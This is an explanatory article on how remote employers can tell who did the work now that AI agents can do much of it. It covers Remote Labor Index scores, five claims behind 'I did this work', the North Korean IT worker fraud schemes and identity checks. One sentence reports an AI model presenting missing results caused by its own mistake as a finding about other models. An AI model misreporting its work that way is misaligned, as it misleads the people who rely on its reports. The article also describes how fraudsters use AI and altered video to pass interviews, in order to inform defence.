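# Proof of personal work in remote employment when AI can stand in

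## Remote work, AI that can do it, and what "I did this work" claims

Remote work is paid work done away from the employer's premises, usually at home and over the internet. Some remote workers are employees with a salary and set hours, and others are freelancers who sell one project at a time. In both cases, the employer may never meet the worker in person and has to infer from indirect evidence who is doing the job. This was always a weakness of remote work, but a tolerable one because good work was hard to fake. Someone who could not program could not hand in working programs month after month without paying someone who could. AI systems can now write many of those programs, and they can also produce reports, drawings and edited video. Good work is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the person being paid did it.

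### What an employer can see

Before hiring, an employer collects evidence of who the applicant is and what they can do, such as a CV, references, an identity card held up to a camera, a video call, and perhaps a test. Most employers collect this evidence only once. During the job, the employer sees activity such as logins, messages, an online status in a chat program, or a voice in a meeting, which shows that somebody or something is operating the account. The finished work is the best evidence of whether the job is getting done, but it is rather poor evidence of who is doing it.

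Office employers rely on the same things, but they also learn a good deal just by sharing a workplace with their staff. A manager who walks past a desk every morning knows that the person typing there is the person who came to the interview. A remote employer has to run checks to learn this, or go without knowing.

Economists who study contracts distinguish hidden information, meaning facts about a worker that the employer can't see, from hidden action, meaning conduct the employer can't see. An applicant who claims five years' experience with databases knows whether this is true, but the employer does not. If an employee reports eight hours of work but spent three of them painting the kitchen, only the employee knows. The two problems need different remedies. A harder interview reduces hidden information but does nothing about hidden action, while paying by results addresses hidden action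 without confirming the worker's identity. AI can worsen both problems, since the same tool can feed an applicant answers during a video call and then do the job once the applicant is hired.

There is some evidence that clients already give less weight to the usual signs of skill. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork through 2,259,060 contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes their results. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings together lost about 7.8% of their power to predict who got hired. Posted hourly rates became a better predictor, and demand for such work fell by about 7%.

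There are two possible explanations for the signals' fall in predictive power. Clients may have stopped believing the signals, now that anyone can produce a polished profile in a minute. Or they may believe them as much as ever but care less about them, because AI has brought the output of an average freelancer closer to that of a good one. Either would hurt skilled workers, but only the first would mean that the employer's problem of hidden information has got worse.

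### How much remote work AI can do alone

How much an employer should worry depends on how much of a remote job AI can do. The most direct measurement is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published in October 2025. To get projects from the real market instead of exercises written for a test, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They discarded whatever an evaluator could not judge from the files alone, and added a few dozen pieces found elsewhere online, with the makers' permission.

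That left 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work, including design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, its accompanying files and the version the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

In the test, an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction) gets the brief and the files and submits its work. Three human evaluators compare each submission with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as matching the professional's, or find it better. The main result is the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues' term for the share of projects in which the AI's version matched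 or beat the human one. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But agreement was easy because nearly every AI submission in 2025 was a clear failure, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the AI's work grew more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports for Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Some of the trade press, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gives 16.1% for the same model, a figure from an earlier version of the July results. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the testing when evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the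 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

The July figure is out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page on its newest model, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, or 99 of 240 projects. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) dates the Fable 5.2 score to 9 November 2026. The best result therefore rose from six projects to 99 in about thirteen months, and more than half of that rise came after July.

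Better models don't explain all of the gain. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as at most $30 per project. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a fussy client would and sent it back for revision. The source of the gain hardly matters to an employer, because a worker can have most of this too. The center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, commercial products that programmers use every day.

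The July results also undercut two habits of thought that a manager might bring to the problem. One is to assume that a long job must have needed a person. On these projects the agents' success rate did not fall as the hours that a professional had needed went up. Transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person does fairly quickly, was still beyond them, while they finished some digital art and code in minutes that would have cost a person hours. (In coding taken by itself, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI.)

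The other habit is to trust a good first impression. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that the picture did not depict. Nobody could see the mismatch without opening the 3D file. The center had also built an automated judge, which was too generous. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of the work of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where they passed 8.3%. A busy manager who looks only at the picture probably does little better than that judge.

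All these scores are for AI working alone, with nobody to answer its questions or comment on drafts. This mattered a great deal in 2025, when evaluators marked 35.7% of the AI deliverables as incomplete and 17.6% as having corrupt or unusable files. In one example, an agent supplied eight seconds of video where the brief asked for eight minutes, which a worker checking the output would notice immediately. So for some of the 141 projects that Fable 5.2 failed, a person might only need to send the work back twice with comments rather than do the project by hand. The index doesn't measure how many, but the center's own critic agent improved the results, which suggests the number is not small.

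The index errs in the other direction for whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, and Brand and Burnham note that each task comes as a single request with all the necessary information attached. Most salaried jobs are not like that. Hinchcliffe, though alarmed by the new score, says it does not mean AI will remove 41.3% of jobs.

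Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried something closer to a real job by giving AI models its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. They count this as failure because a manager would have sent every piece of work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in the title, and none reached the employee standard. The leading model passes 45.9% of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a separate set of 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes.

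Together, these results suggest that in most jobs, a remote employee who handed everything to an agent without checking it would eventually submit something embarrassing. An employee who checked and corrected the work could probably already leave much of it to AI. Epoch's staff do this with basic charts, and Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets a chart right on the first attempt.

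### Five claims in one sentence

A worker who sends in a report and says "I did this work" is making five claims to the employer. Any of them can be false while others are true, and they need different evidence.

The identity claim is that the person doing the job is the person the employer hired, so the person named on the contract is the one who attends meetings and logs in. The claim is false when one person interviews and another starts work, or when someone works under another person's name, as North Korean workers have done at foreign companies. It does not cover the quality of the work.

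Personal performance means that the hired person did the work, and not another person or a machine in their place. A translator who uses a dictionary has still done the translation. Somewhere between using a dictionary and having an AI agent return the whole text, tool use becomes substitution, which means having someone or something else do the work one was hired to do. Where the line falls depends partly on what the two sides agreed. A client who orders AI-made work, for example, has little reason to object that the freelancer used AI. These agreements are changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published with Upwork in November 2026, finds that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

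Exclusivity means that an employee works for no one else during the hours an employer pays for. Because this claim is about hours, it matters a lot for a salaried employee and very little for a freelancer on a fixed price, who is expected to have other clients. The clearest violation is overemployment, which means holding two or more full-time jobs with overlapping hours, usually without telling the employers. AI makes it easier to violate exclusivity unnoticed, because an employee who finishes a day's work by eleven in the morning can spend the afternoon working for another employer.

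The competence claim is that the worker has the skill the work appears to show. This matters even when the work is good, because the employer is usually paying for more than the finished work. The same worker will have to answer a customer's question on the phone, notice when a plan is foolish, repair the system at night, and perhaps supervise others next year. Until recently, the finished work was good evidence that the worker could do all of this.

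Answerability means that someone can explain the work, vouches for it and bears the consequences if it is wrong. These are separate conditions, since explaining requires understanding, vouching requires a statement that others can hold the person to, and bearing the consequences requires being someone an employer or court can find. A person can be answerable for work they did not do themselves. A senior engineer, for example, can answer for drawings that junior staff made because the engineer has read them, signs them and could lose a licence over them.

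AI weakens the evidence for some of these claims much more than for others. Finished work used to support the claims of both personal performance and competence, because faking either meant secretly hiring a skilled person for close to the price of the job. In July 2026, an agent on the Remote Labor Index worked within a cap of $50 or $150, compared with an average human price of about $633, and an agent won't reveal the arrangement or demand more money. Good work has become weaker evidence of a skilled worker by about as much as the cost of faking it has dropped, at least in the kinds of work that AI does well. The identity claim is less affected because it never rested on finished work.

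### Five test cases

The following cases show how the claims differ. In each, the employer is satisfied with the work, and the worker has not told them about the arrangement.

An engineer does two full-time jobs well, writing the code for both. A person hired under a stolen identity does good work themselves, for only one employer. A worker secretly pays a cheaper contractor to do the job, goes to the meetings and keeps the difference. Another worker has an AI agent do nearly everything and reads none of the work before it goes out. Another uses AI heavily, checks all of the work and signs it.

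| Case | Identity | Personal performance | Exclusivity | Competence | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer doing two full-time jobs well | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Person hired under a stolen identity who does good work | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Worker who secretly pays a cheaper contractor | Holds | Fails | Open | Open | Open |
| Worker whose AI agent does nearly everything, unread | Holds | Fails | Open | Open | Fails |
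| Worker who uses AI heavily, checks all of it and signs it | Holds | Open | Holds | Largely holds | Holds |

Some of these entries need defending. The person with the stolen identity can explain every line of the work, and would do so willingly. But the contract is in someone else's name, so if the work turns out to contain something harmful, the employer's lawyers will contact a person who had nothing to do with it. The worker therefore fails on answerability, despite having more skill and putting in more honest effort than two or three of the others.

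When a worker secretly uses a contractor, the identity claim holds only as long as the contractor never logs in as the worker. Once the two share a password, an outsider is using the company's systems under an employee's name, and the situation begins to resemble the stolen identity case. The worker's competence remains unknown because the good work is evidence only of the contractor's skill. Whether the worker can answer for the work depends on whether they read what the contractor sends. The employer can at least find and dismiss a worker who used a real name.

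Most of the row stays the same if an AI agent replaces the contractor, which is some reason to think that the two cases deserve similar treatment. But the contractor could explain the work if asked and could face consequences for it. When nobody has read what an agent produced, there may be no person who knows why it looks as it does. The worker is still partly answerable, since they can lose the job over it, but signing work they haven't read is vouching for it in name only. Exclusivity is undetermined in both rows because it depends on whether the worker spends the freed hours on another employer, on leisure, or on this job.

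The engineer with two jobs fails only on exclusivity. How serious that is depends on whether the employer was paying for forty hours or for working software, and many contracts are vague about this.

The worker who checks and signs everything is the hardest to classify, and is probably the most common of the five or soon will be. The claim of competence is largely true, since a person who can find the mistakes in a piece of work has most, though perhaps not all, of the skill needed to make it. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the worker personally did the work, because that depends on what the job was. The worker did the job if it was to produce correct quarterly figures, but the same conduct is substitution if a client paid for illustrations drawn by hand.

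## Remote workers who are not the people hired: the North Korean schemes

Many real workers, like the one in the test case, do good work under a stolen identity, and the best documented of them are North Korean. For years, the North Korean government has had software workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names and hand over most of their pay. American courts have convicted people who helped them, and security researchers have watched some of the teams at work, so outsiders know a good deal about how the scheme runs but less about how big it is.

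The workers have to hide their identities because hardly any employer could lawfully hire them. One UN Security Council resolution bars member states from giving North Koreans work permits without special approval, and another gave states until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory. Many are still abroad. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea, took over monitoring these sanctions after a UN panel of experts disbanded. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation) estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers were in China in early 2025, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea and 150 to 300 in Russia. Small groups work from Laos and several African countries. Nearly all the workers answer to ministries, military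 bodies or party offices under UN sanctions. One team of fifteen lived in the dormitory of a clothing factory in Dandong, on the Chinese side of the border.

### From a borrowed name to a salary

A team needs a name that will pass a background check, so it often uses a real person's. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans from New Jersey, helped run a scheme that used the stolen identities of at least 80 other people, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). Some people lend their names willingly. Between 2019 and 2022, three American men gave their own identities to workers they knew were overseas, the Justice Department said when the men pleaded guilty in November 2025. They were facilitators, people paid to lend an identity, a face, an address or an internet connection to a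 worker who is hiding who or where they are.

Then the team applies for a very large number of jobs. *People, Process, Personas*, by Nisos, a US company that investigates threats from employees and applicants, follows one cell of 22 operatives from December 2024 to September 2025. They sent at least 166,893 applications and received 76 offers. *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that they took part in more than 21,645 interviews. That is one offer for about 2,200 applications, or for about 285 interviews (some presumably repeat rounds for the same job). So employers seem to have turned these applicants away after nearly every ordinary interview. The cell got through by trying an enormous number of employers, with almost no effort per attempt, and each operative still averaged three or four offers.

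A company normally posts a remote employee a laptop, and its security staff can see roughly where that laptop connects from. In these schemes, the laptop goes to the home of a facilitator, who keeps it online and gives the worker a way to control it from abroad. The company therefore sees an employee who logs in every day from an American address. Investigators call a home that hosts these machines a laptop farm. Kejia Wang supervised at least five facilitators, who between them hosted hundreds of computers. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers.

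Facilitators do more than look after laptops. The FBI (2025) reported that their services include setting up bank accounts, opening accounts on job sites and forwarding company laptops overseas. Some also stand in for the worker when an employer needs to see someone in person. Two of the three men who lent their names, including a serving soldier, took drug tests for workers abroad.

The worker then receives tasks, hands in code and answers messages like any other employee. According to the MSMT, the worker usually belongs to a team whose manager must ensure that each member brings in at least $10,000 a month. The salary goes to an account in the false name, to a third party's account or to a shell company. Kejia and Zhenxing Wang set up several companies with no staff or operations, which received millions of dollars from American employers and sent much of it overseas.

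Workers keep little of the money they earn. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October, estimates that the state receives 85–90% of what the workers generate. According to the MSMT, workers owe half their income to the organisation that sent them, typically another 5–10% to the government, and further cuts to partners and superiors. Some keep 5–10%, and some have to pay out of their own pocket. These can't all be shares of the original salary, because the six American facilitators in the Wang scheme received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of its revenue, which leaves no room for the state to take 90%. The FBI's figure probably refers to what remains after the facilitators are paid.

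### The cases in court

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months, after both had pleaded guilty. The judge also ordered them to forfeit a combined $600,000. Eight other defendants in the case, six Chinese and two Taiwanese, are still at large, and the State Department is offering up to $5 million for information.

In November 2025, the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas from three separate cases. According to the department, the schemes involved more than 136 companies and more than 18 stolen identities in total, and generated more than $2.2 million in revenue for North Korea.

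| Case | Companies | Pay from employers | What the facilitators got | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Massachusetts (2021–2024) | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 among six people | Sentences of 108 and 92 months, April 2026; eight defendants at large |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis, Georgia (2019–2022) | Not stated | About $1.28 million | At least $3,450, $4,500 and $51,397 | Guilty pleas, November 2025 |
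| Prince, Florida (2020–2024) | More than 64 | More than $943,069 | More than $89,000 for Prince | Guilty plea, November 2025; two co-defendants not yet tried at that date |
| Didenko, District of Columbia | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million | Guilty plea, November 2025 |

Revenue per employer averages about $50,000 in the Wang case and about $16,000 in the November pleas. The second figure is too low because the $2.2 million total seems to leave out what clients of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to North Koreans and others, earned at 40 companies. The total is almost exactly the Georgia and Florida sums added together. Without Didenko's 40 companies, the average is about $23,000. In the Florida case alone, it is under $15,000.

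These are small sums for software jobs. The MSMT puts the average North Korean IT worker's earnings at $10,000 a month, so the typical employer in these cases paid for roughly six weeks to five months of work. The simplest explanation is that most of the jobs ended quickly, because the employer grew suspicious, the work was poor, or the contract was short. Prosecutors can also count only the payments they trace, and the average may include a few workers who stayed for years. But the numbers do not support the idea that the usual victim employs a North Korean engineer for a long time without noticing.

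Companies in the Wang case also spent at least $3 million on lawyers, network repairs and other damage, or roughly 60 cents for every dollar they had paid in salary.

### How much the state earns

There are three official estimates of the schemes' total revenue. In a March 2024 report, the UN panel of experts put it at $250–600 million a year, from about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimated $350–800 million for 2024. The US Treasury put it at "nearly $800 million" for the same year in a March 2026 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

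Treasury's figure is probably not independent of the MSMT's estimate. Treasury gives no method, its figure matches the top of the MSMT's range, and the United States is one of the MSMT's eleven members. The MSMT attributes its range to information from a participating government and does not show the calculation. It says revenue was modestly lower in 2024 than in 2023, but comparing its range with the UN panel's lower one would suggest that revenue had risen, so the two ranges cannot belong to the same series.

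The MSMT's figures allow a rough check. It counts between about 1,450 and 3,200 workers, at home and abroad. At $10,000 a month each, they would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, the top of which barely reaches the bottom of its range. To bring in $800 million, 3,200 workers would need to average almost $21,000 a month. That is possible, because the MSMT calls its headcount conservative, a 2023 UN estimate put the number of workers overseas at as many as 10,000, and the best earners can make $100,000 in a month. But the middle or lower part of the range looks easier to defend than the number the Treasury chose.

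The UN panel's figures have a similar problem. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports from the same document that all North Korean workers overseas, including those in construction, hospitality, medicine and IT, earned about $500 million. The upper estimate for 4,000 IT workers alone is higher, though a thousand of them worked from inside North Korea.

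Court records can't settle the matter, because the Wang, Georgia and Florida cases together account for a little over $7 million across several years, less than 3% of the lowest estimate for a single year. Almost all the other evidence comes from intelligence that governments do not publish. 38 North, a website that analyses North Korean affairs, praises the detail of the MSMT's work in *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), but finds that the MSMT collects separate examples of money laundering without mapping how the money moves through the system as a whole.

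In a statement that the German broadcaster DW reported in May 2026, North Korea called the accusations "an absurd slander to tarnish the image of our country". Kejia Wang's guilty plea is hard to reconcile with that denial, since Wang travelled to China to meet people in the scheme, including a former classmate whom Wang knew to be North Korean. But nobody outside the governments concerned can check either side's account of how many hundreds of millions are involved.

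### What AI changed

Until recently, the scheme depended on skilled people whom the state picked young and trained for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) argues that AI has removed this limit. In August 2025 the company described many Claude accounts that it linked to North Korean remote workers. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had a job. By subject, 61% was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation, and 3% work on servers.

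Anthropic's investigators concluded that these operators could not write basic code, fix errors or send a professional email without Claude. In Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions, they asked how to use Outlook, what a smiley meant, and how to interpret a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic. Yet according to Anthropic, the operators passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers. By this account, they misrepresented both their identities and their abilities, and the finished work exposed neither deception.

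This happened shortly before the first Remote Labor Index results, in which AI agents working alone failed nearly every project. The operators evidently did much better with similar technology by asking one question at a time, pasting in the reviewer's comments and trying again. A person who understands little of the work can do this, and it was apparently enough for routine website code.

Anthropic's conclusion is partly open to doubt. The company could see what people asked Claude but not what they could do without it, and a competent programmer with four jobs might also hand over every small task. It also could not see directly whether employers were satisfied, and it relied on public reporting for its statement that the operators worked at Fortune 500 companies. The accounts it found are not a fair sample of all the workers, because those who rely most on a chatbot leave the most traces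 in it. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued on 31 July by the eleven governments of the MSMT, states that the workers often have high-level IT skills. This description and Anthropic's could both be accurate, since AI may have added a second, less able group of workers and made the trained group faster.

It is harder to dispute that AI helps the workers pass as other people. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group that the company calls Jasper Sleet. The group has used AI to generate lists of plausible names, pick out the skills that job advertisements ask for, and put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents. It has also used voice-changing software to disguise their accents during interviews. One photograph, slightly altered, appeared on the CVs of different invented people.

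Some applicants use AI during interviews. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a candidate who used a Florida resident's stolen details to apply to the company for a job as an AI architect in June 2025. The candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, and the interviewers concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. When they asked how a recent hurricane had affected the candidate's home, the candidate reported a little wind and rain, although there had been no hurricane.

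Once hired, the workers use AI to translate documents, keep their tone consistent across email and chat, and answer technical questions outside their experience. Microsoft notes that many ordinary employees make the same requests, such as asking for help with an email reply. An employer could not tell from such requests in the logs who had typed them. As of March 2026, Microsoft had seen hostile groups conduct only early experiments with AI agents. Agents have improved a good deal since then, so that may soon change.

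### One job shared among several people

According to the FBI's October 2026 notice, the scheme has become more spread out. Dozens of North Korean teams now pay Americans and others for a wider range of tasks, such as appearing on camera, sitting in on interviews or meetings, giving fingerprints, or handing over social media accounts with years of genuine history. The teams now use more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose less in any one police search. They look for Americans in financial trouble, lie about their own identities, and have sometimes threatened violence to make people continue.

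Some North Korean teams now win jobs at Western companies and pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, a fraction of the salary to do the work. Freelancers may also send the applications and attend the interviews. According to the FBI, using paid helpers lets the teams avoid detection and hold more jobs at once.

This scheme combines the secret contractor from the test cases with the stolen identity, so it fails personal performance as well. The teams still hire people to do the work even though AI is cheap, and the FBI does not say why they don't use agents instead. One plausible reason is that agents get too much of a whole job wrong, as Epoch AI found when it tried to automate its own staff's work. A freelancer in Lagos who uses AI may be the cheapest reliable way to get the work done.

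Nisos found the same kind of outsourcing in the cell it studied, along with two other ways of dividing a job. Operatives managed one to four false identities each and were responsible for getting each one's work done. When an American facilitator fronted the job, the facilitator and the operative probably split the pay equally.

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a different division of labour, drawing on the internal Slack workspaces of a North Korean team that a researcher accessed by winning its members' trust. The team has developers, who do the technical work, and callers, who are chosen for their spoken English and attend interviews and client meetings. The account follows a new caller who goes by the name Jasmine. She had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. Within days of arriving she had a false identity, a quota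 of online accounts to create, and an interview with a client's chief executive.

| Arrangement | Who the employer talks to | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Operative working alone | The operative | The operative, often with AI |
| American in front | The American facilitator | The operative |
| Outsourced job | The operative | A freelancer in another country |
| Caller and developer | An operative picked for spoken English | One or more other operatives |

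The team's shared workbook held about 1,200 identities, all female and all but one born between 1995 and 1998. Most were invented, and birthdays were already filled in for identities that did not yet have names. An AI tool wrote their employment histories from a fixed set of instructions, and ChatGPT produced whole biographies, including a timed five-minute introduction for interviews. One sheet, however, contained the home addresses, identification numbers, bank details and credit scores of three real American women.

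McKenzie also believes that a US staffing agency was a front for the team and that its American chief executive placed the operatives with clients. That accusation rests on one investigator's reading of the messages, and no court has tested it. Two team members were already billing a client for work on Okta and Auth0, products that companies use to control who can log in to their systems. One had told colleagues that he had no experience with Auth0.

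In arrangements like these, it is hard to say who "the worker" is. The name may belong to a woman in Florida who knows nothing about the scheme, while the voice on the call, the typing and the address belong to three other people. A video interview shows that someone with the right face can talk, but not who will write the code, and a location check shows only where the laptop is. The next section covers how employers can link these pieces.

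### When the work is good

Some of these workers did well enough to be trusted. The clearest example is a Georgia indictment of four North Koreans, which the Justice Department made public in June 2025. The defendants are at large, and the allegations have not gone to trial. Prosecutors say that one of the men joined a blockchain company in Atlanta in December 2020 under a stolen identity, and that another joined a company in Serbia in May 2021 under a false name. The Serbian company later hired a third member of the group on the second man's recommendation. Their employers gave the first two men projects with access to company cryptocurrency. The two allegedly took about $915,000 between them in February and March 2022, nine months after the second man started and fifteen months after the first.

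Not every such worker is planning a theft. 38 North criticises the MSMT for treating wage-earning as part of hacking, when the two may have different purposes and involve different people. The suspects in a 2024 theft of $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, were probably IT workers, and they were so bad at laundering money that they struggled to move what they had stolen. The cell that Nisos studied wanted salaries and avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have become suspicious. A team with monthly quotas gains more from keeping an employer satisfied than from robbing it, at least until the job ends.

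But an employer can be satisfied with the work and still be harmed by paying for it. The money helps to support bodies that develop weapons, though the MSMT adds that part of it pays for construction and consumer goods. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that an employer may also be liable under sanctions law even if it knew nothing about the scheme.

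The employer's data leaves the company even when nobody sets out to steal it. The FBI says most of the workers must record their screens so that their superiors can follow their day, and the recordings end up on machines the employer doesn't control. Some also take data deliberately. In early 2024 a member of the Wang scheme took files, including technical data under US arms export controls, from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment.

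Firing these workers can lead to extortion. Mandiant, Google's security company, told the MSMT that fired workers used to recommend their other false identities to the company, hoping to be rehired. Since late October 2024, more of them have threatened to publish the employer's source code or give it to a competitor, and they have picked larger targets. The name on the contract is little help to a threatened company because it belongs to somebody else.

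Among the schemes' victims, the people whose identities were stolen benefit least when the worker does the job well. In the Wang case, more than 80 Americans had jobs in their names that they never held. Such people may also be turned away when they apply for jobs themselves, so the FBI advises companies against relying on lists of names linked to North Korean workers.

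## Checking identity at hiring and during the job

An employer who never meets a worker has to check three things: whether the claimed identity belongs to a real person, whether the applicant is that person, and whether the same person is still doing the job months later. Employers often speak of these checks as a single task. They can easily mistake good evidence on one for good evidence on all three, and most impostors depend on that mistake.

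The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the first two questions separately in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines are a standard for online services, chiefly those of the federal government, but the same logic applies to hiring. The checker first works out which real person the details refer to, and confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. The checker then confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the authorities issued the documents, a step NIST calls verification.

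After hiring, most companies check that a login is valid, not who is using it. This is called authentication, which NIST defines as proving possession and control of something linked to the account, such as a security key. If an employee lends the key to someone else, that person can pass every login.

### A genuine passport and the wrong worker

In January 2023 a man in Shenyang, China, applied for a software job at a Virginia company using a CV in the name of Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong. Vong was a real US citizen who worked in a Maryland nail salon and had no degree and no experience as a developer. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that someone calling himself Vong did well in an online interview with a senior developer, who took a screenshot. The chief executive then interviewed the real Vong, who held up a Maryland driving licence and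 a US passport, and the company took another screenshot.

The company put Vong on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised an identity card giving him access to government buildings and systems. He installed remote access software on the company laptop, the man in Shenyang did the programming, and someone other than Vong attended the daily meetings. Between 2021 and 2024, Vong had similar arrangements with at least 13 companies, which together paid him more than $970,000, according to the Department of Justice's December 2025 press release, *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. He received 15 months in prison.

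Vong was a real person, the documents were genuine, and the man who showed them was their owner. But the company had not established that he was the man doing the work. Investigators believe that two screenshots, which the company had from the start, show different men. The identity checks missed the fraud, which was exposed after a security clearance application suggested that Vong might have another job. Nobody compared the screenshots until the company had already fired him.

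### What each check can show

US employers must inspect identity and work documents for every new hire and record the result on Form I-9. About 14% of them also use E-Verify, a federal online system that compares the form's details with government records, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. A match is good evidence that the identity exists and that its owner is allowed to work in the United States, but E-Verify generally cannot confirm that a document belongs to the person presenting it.

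Federal agents raided Glenn Valley Foods, a meat plant in Omaha, in June 2025, even though the plant had used E-Verify. The owner told CBS News, in *Workplace raids demonstrate the vulnerability of the federal E-Verify system*, that it "did everything right". The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE (2025), reported about 70 people working there under stolen identities and more than 100 victims. These workers came to the plant every day, so their managers could easily have told whether the same people were still doing the job, but they had the wrong names for them.

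E-Verify includes a photo comparison, but only for a US passport, passport card, green card or work permit, according to an article on the legal website JD Supra. The comparison protects against the common trick of putting a new face on somebody else's papers. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, the security company Huntress' account of its 2026 investigations, describes a sales employee whose identity numbers were all valid. The name, birth date and place matched a person whose police mugshot was online, but the face was different. A worker can avoid the photo comparison by presenting a driving licence, and Vong would have passed it because the passport showed his own face.

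On a live video call, an interviewer can compare the applicant's face with their identity document, but altered video makes this check less reliable. Allwork.Space (2025) describes an applicant called Ivan who used face-altering software in an interview for a senior engineering job at Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication. The recruiter noticed that Ivan's expressions were slightly out of step with his words, but better software may not have this flaw. The video also doesn't have to come from the laptop's camera. On one suspect's company laptop, Huntress found traces of a device that registers as a webcam and can feed any video stream into a Zoom call.

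An in-person meeting rules out altered video. NIST requires one for its highest level of assurance, with a trained official present and at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint. The July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* also recommends in-person interviews, but warns that North Korean teams now send paid helpers to meet clients face to face. The interviews are still useful because a helper who has to travel costs more than one at a webcam, and the employer can compare the face at the meeting with the one on later calls.

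Employers have to check identity again after hiring to find out whether the same person is still working. Comparing an unscheduled video call with a picture from the hiring interview would have exposed the Vong scheme on the first morning. It would not expose an American facilitator who attends every meeting personally and passes the tasks abroad, because the face would match even though someone else does the work.

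| Check | Does the identity exist? | Is the applicant its owner? | Is the same person working later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting documents | Some evidence, but good forgeries pass | Some, from the photo | None |
| E-Verify | Strong evidence | Little, except where it compares photos | None |
| Live video with a document | Some evidence | Good, unless someone has altered the video or the document | None |
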